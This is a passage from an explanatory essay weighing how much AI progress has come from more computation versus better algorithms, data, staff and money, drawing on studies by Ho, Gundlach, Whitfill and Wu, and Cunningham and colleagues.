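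Computation still matters, because a laboratory can keep improving its models by multiplying its computation at a steady rate. But diminishing returns mean that a one-time improvement in hardware, such as a chip twice as fast, brings a one-time gain.

### Dividing progress between computation and algorithms

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of more computation and better algorithms on progress in language models. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each training token became more useful every year, at rates estimated from the data. If a later model reached the same loss with less computation, they took that as evidence of better algorithms.

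"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8× a year. Between 2014 and 2023 this would compound to about 22,000×, while the computation that laboratories used grew roughly a million times. On a logarithmic scale, computation contributed somewhat under two-thirds of the combined growth.

The halving time is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, algorithms would become 17 million times as efficient at the shorter halving time, but only about 190 times as efficient at the longer one.

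The paper also estimates how much each factor lowered the loss between particular pairs of models. The result depends on the order in which the factors are added, so Ho and colleagues averaged over all orders. The table adds up their figures for scale (more weights and more data) and for efficiency.

| Older model | Newer model | Due to scale | Due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
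| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

Scale accounts for most of the gain in every row, and its share is larger in later years. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly, so they think the share most likely rose because spending on computation grew faster.

Even with more data, Ho and colleagues' method could not cleanly separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger models, because researchers tended to introduce the two together. They also never observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison.

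Later estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms range from 2.1× to 10×. Gundlach and colleagues arrive at 2.1× by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. They also cite estimates of 3.5× from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and 10× from Anson Ho (2026), which cover all methods of improving a model, not only pretraining.

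The last column below shows physical computation's share of the growth in effective computation (physical computation times efficiency), measured on a logarithmic scale and assuming physical computation grows 4.5× a year.

| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency gain per year | Share from physical computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.1× | 67% |
| GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 2.5× | 62% |
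| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.8× | 59% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All methods | 3.5× | 55% |
| Ho (2026) | All methods | 10× | 40% |

Physical computation accounts for roughly 40% to 70% of the growth in effective computation, but better chips supplied only a small part of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the electrical capacity of its data centres tripled each year. More efficient chips thus supplied a factor of about 1.3, which matches the 30% yearly gain in computation per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the growth in computing power, and roughly a tenth of the growth in effective computation if algorithms improved 2.8× a year. The rest of the growth in computing power came from buying or renting more chips. Better chips may have contributed more indirectly, since investors might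 not have paid for so much computation at 2012 prices.

### Whether better algorithms need scale

These shares assume that an algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing the components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. No single replacement raised the computation needed by as much as 2×. Together, the improvements they tested made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main kind of language model before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap.

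They then trained both kinds of model at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows, so its advantage widens with scale. Extending the trend gives an advantage of 77× at 2017 budgets and 352× at 2023 budgets.

The Chinchilla recipe adds a further 3.7× at 2023 budgets, and improvements that help equally at every scale add 2.6×. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is tiny by current standards, better algorithms may have gained only about 20×. That is less than the 32× from a decade of doubling every two years, the Moore's law rate.

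The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose that a laboratory uses more computation to train a larger mixture-of-experts model every year, but finds no new algorithms. The model's efficiency would rise about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but would stay at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer.

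This result would move much of the credit from algorithms to computation, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain if the difference between the two trends is 25% larger or smaller. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning might narrow the LSTM's gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Their experiments also leave out training data and everything since 2023, including reinforcement learning.

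Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme model in which capabilities equal training computation multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithmic quality or training computation. Once algorithmic quality has caught up with training computation, improving it further adds nothing until the laboratory trains at a larger scale. Nobody claims that AI works exactly like this, but if it does even partly, a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress, and researchers might miss good ideas because they lacked the computation to test them at the scale where they help.

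### Whether researchers can replace computation

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 on experiments and the rest on the final training runs of its models. The proportions are similar for Chinese companies and the developers of the open OLMo 3 models. More hardware could therefore speed up progress by letting staff try more ideas, as it could in the laboratory described at the start, which waits 20 days for each trial.

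Staff might also get more out of each experiment by designing it better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computation in this way. They used data on headcount, wages, computation and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

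The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company increases its computation per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computation. If it is above 1, computation and labour are substitutes, and a company with plenty of labour could make progress without many more chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra employees soon run short of computation.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways:

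- In the first, the input is FLOPs. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies increased their computation per employee by more than the change in relative prices. The elasticity is 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes.
- In the second, the input is the number of experiments the company can run at the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew. The elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the two are almost perfect complements.

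The second approach seems closer to how laboratories work, especially if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small experiments can miss large gains. But its data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was one-third of training computation for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Because of this assumption, training computation appears on both sides of the second regression, and the estimated elasticity depends only on how headcount moved with prices. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI implies that experiments used nine times as much computation as final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one-third, although the two figures may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu say that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed over time.

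Whether chips and labour are complements matters more now that AI systems do some of the research themselves. If they are, a laboratory that automated all its researchers but bought no more chips would soon slow down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in research, but only in cases where computation is not a bottleneck.

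Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive a laboratory's research becomes when its AI model improves by one point on the Epoch index. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point even if the engineers' reports are accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt. By this calculation, progress still depends on adding more chips and people, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

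AI labour also needs chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that replaces people with AI agents shifts spending from wages to inference, and some of that inference is decoding limited by memory bandwidth. As this continues, the distinction between computation and labour will matter less, and memory bandwidth may matter more to the pace of research than it did when the data for the studies above were collected.

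Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a direct test of what limits research. Laboratories could ask their managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. This applies the marginal test described at the start to research. A randomised experiment inside a laboratory would be better, but expensive.

Companies' spending gives a rough indication of how much each input contributes to output. A company that spends well sets each input's share of its budget equal to the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If most of the rest went on chips and the power to run them, 1% more computation would have raised output about twice as much as 1% more staff. This comparison relies on what companies believed when they set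 their budgets, and those beliefs may have been mistaken.

### What a count of FLOPs leaves out

Almost all of these studies measure computation in FLOPs, so they cannot separate the speed of arithmetic from the speed of memory. Ho and colleagues calculate training computation as six FLOPs per weight per token, regardless of the chip used. Thompson and colleagues also use a second measure, the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed and the training time. Whitfill and Wu measure the price of computation in FLOPs per dollar.

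Suppose a laboratory replaces its chips with others that have the same peak speed but twice the memory bandwidth, and utilisation rises from 20% to 30%. It can then do 1.5 times as many FLOPs in the same time and train a better model. Ho and colleagues' method would record this as more computation. Thompson and colleagues' second measure would show no change in computation, so the improvement would look like a better algorithm, and under neither method would it be attributed to memory bandwidth.

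Gundlach and colleagues also do not count software such as FlashAttention as algorithmic progress, because it saves time and energy by moving fewer bytes, without changing the number of FLOPs. Their comparison may understate what the transformer gained on real hardware, because it counts only the FLOPs that each model needs. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a text in order, which probably leaves more of a GPU idle than a transformer does.

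These studies therefore support the claim that more computation produced better models, but not the claim that memory bandwidth limited computation. Of these sources, only Hooker, writing about the decades before GPUs, identifies memory bandwidth as the obstacle, and that argument is historical and does not measure the effect of bandwidth.

### Limits other than hardware

Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better data. Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether newer models needed fewer tokens because they learned more from each one or because the tokens were better. Beren Millidge (2025), in an essay cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets in which the newest reportedly gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, although most older ones were within a factor of three of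 each other.

A shortage of data can limit progress even when chips are plentiful, as when a laboratory waits ten days for experts to grade answers. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text for pretraining probably gives a one-time boost, while companies can more easily produce new data for later stages of training, perhaps using AI. They found almost no public information on what laboratories spend on data.

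Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic also grew 2× to 3× a year between 2022 and 2024, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Because staff, computation and spending all rose together, it is harder to credit progress to computation alone.

Money may become the tightest limit on growth in computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. So far, leading laboratories have therefore been able to grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. If the top two started with 20% and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calculates that growth of 4× a year would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting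 from perhaps $1 trillion, which it considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Competition for chips is already raising prices. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. A laboratory that cannot pay these prices is short of both money and hardware, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two shortages apart.

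Local opposition can also stop a laboratory from using computation it can afford. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opponents got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in the past three years.
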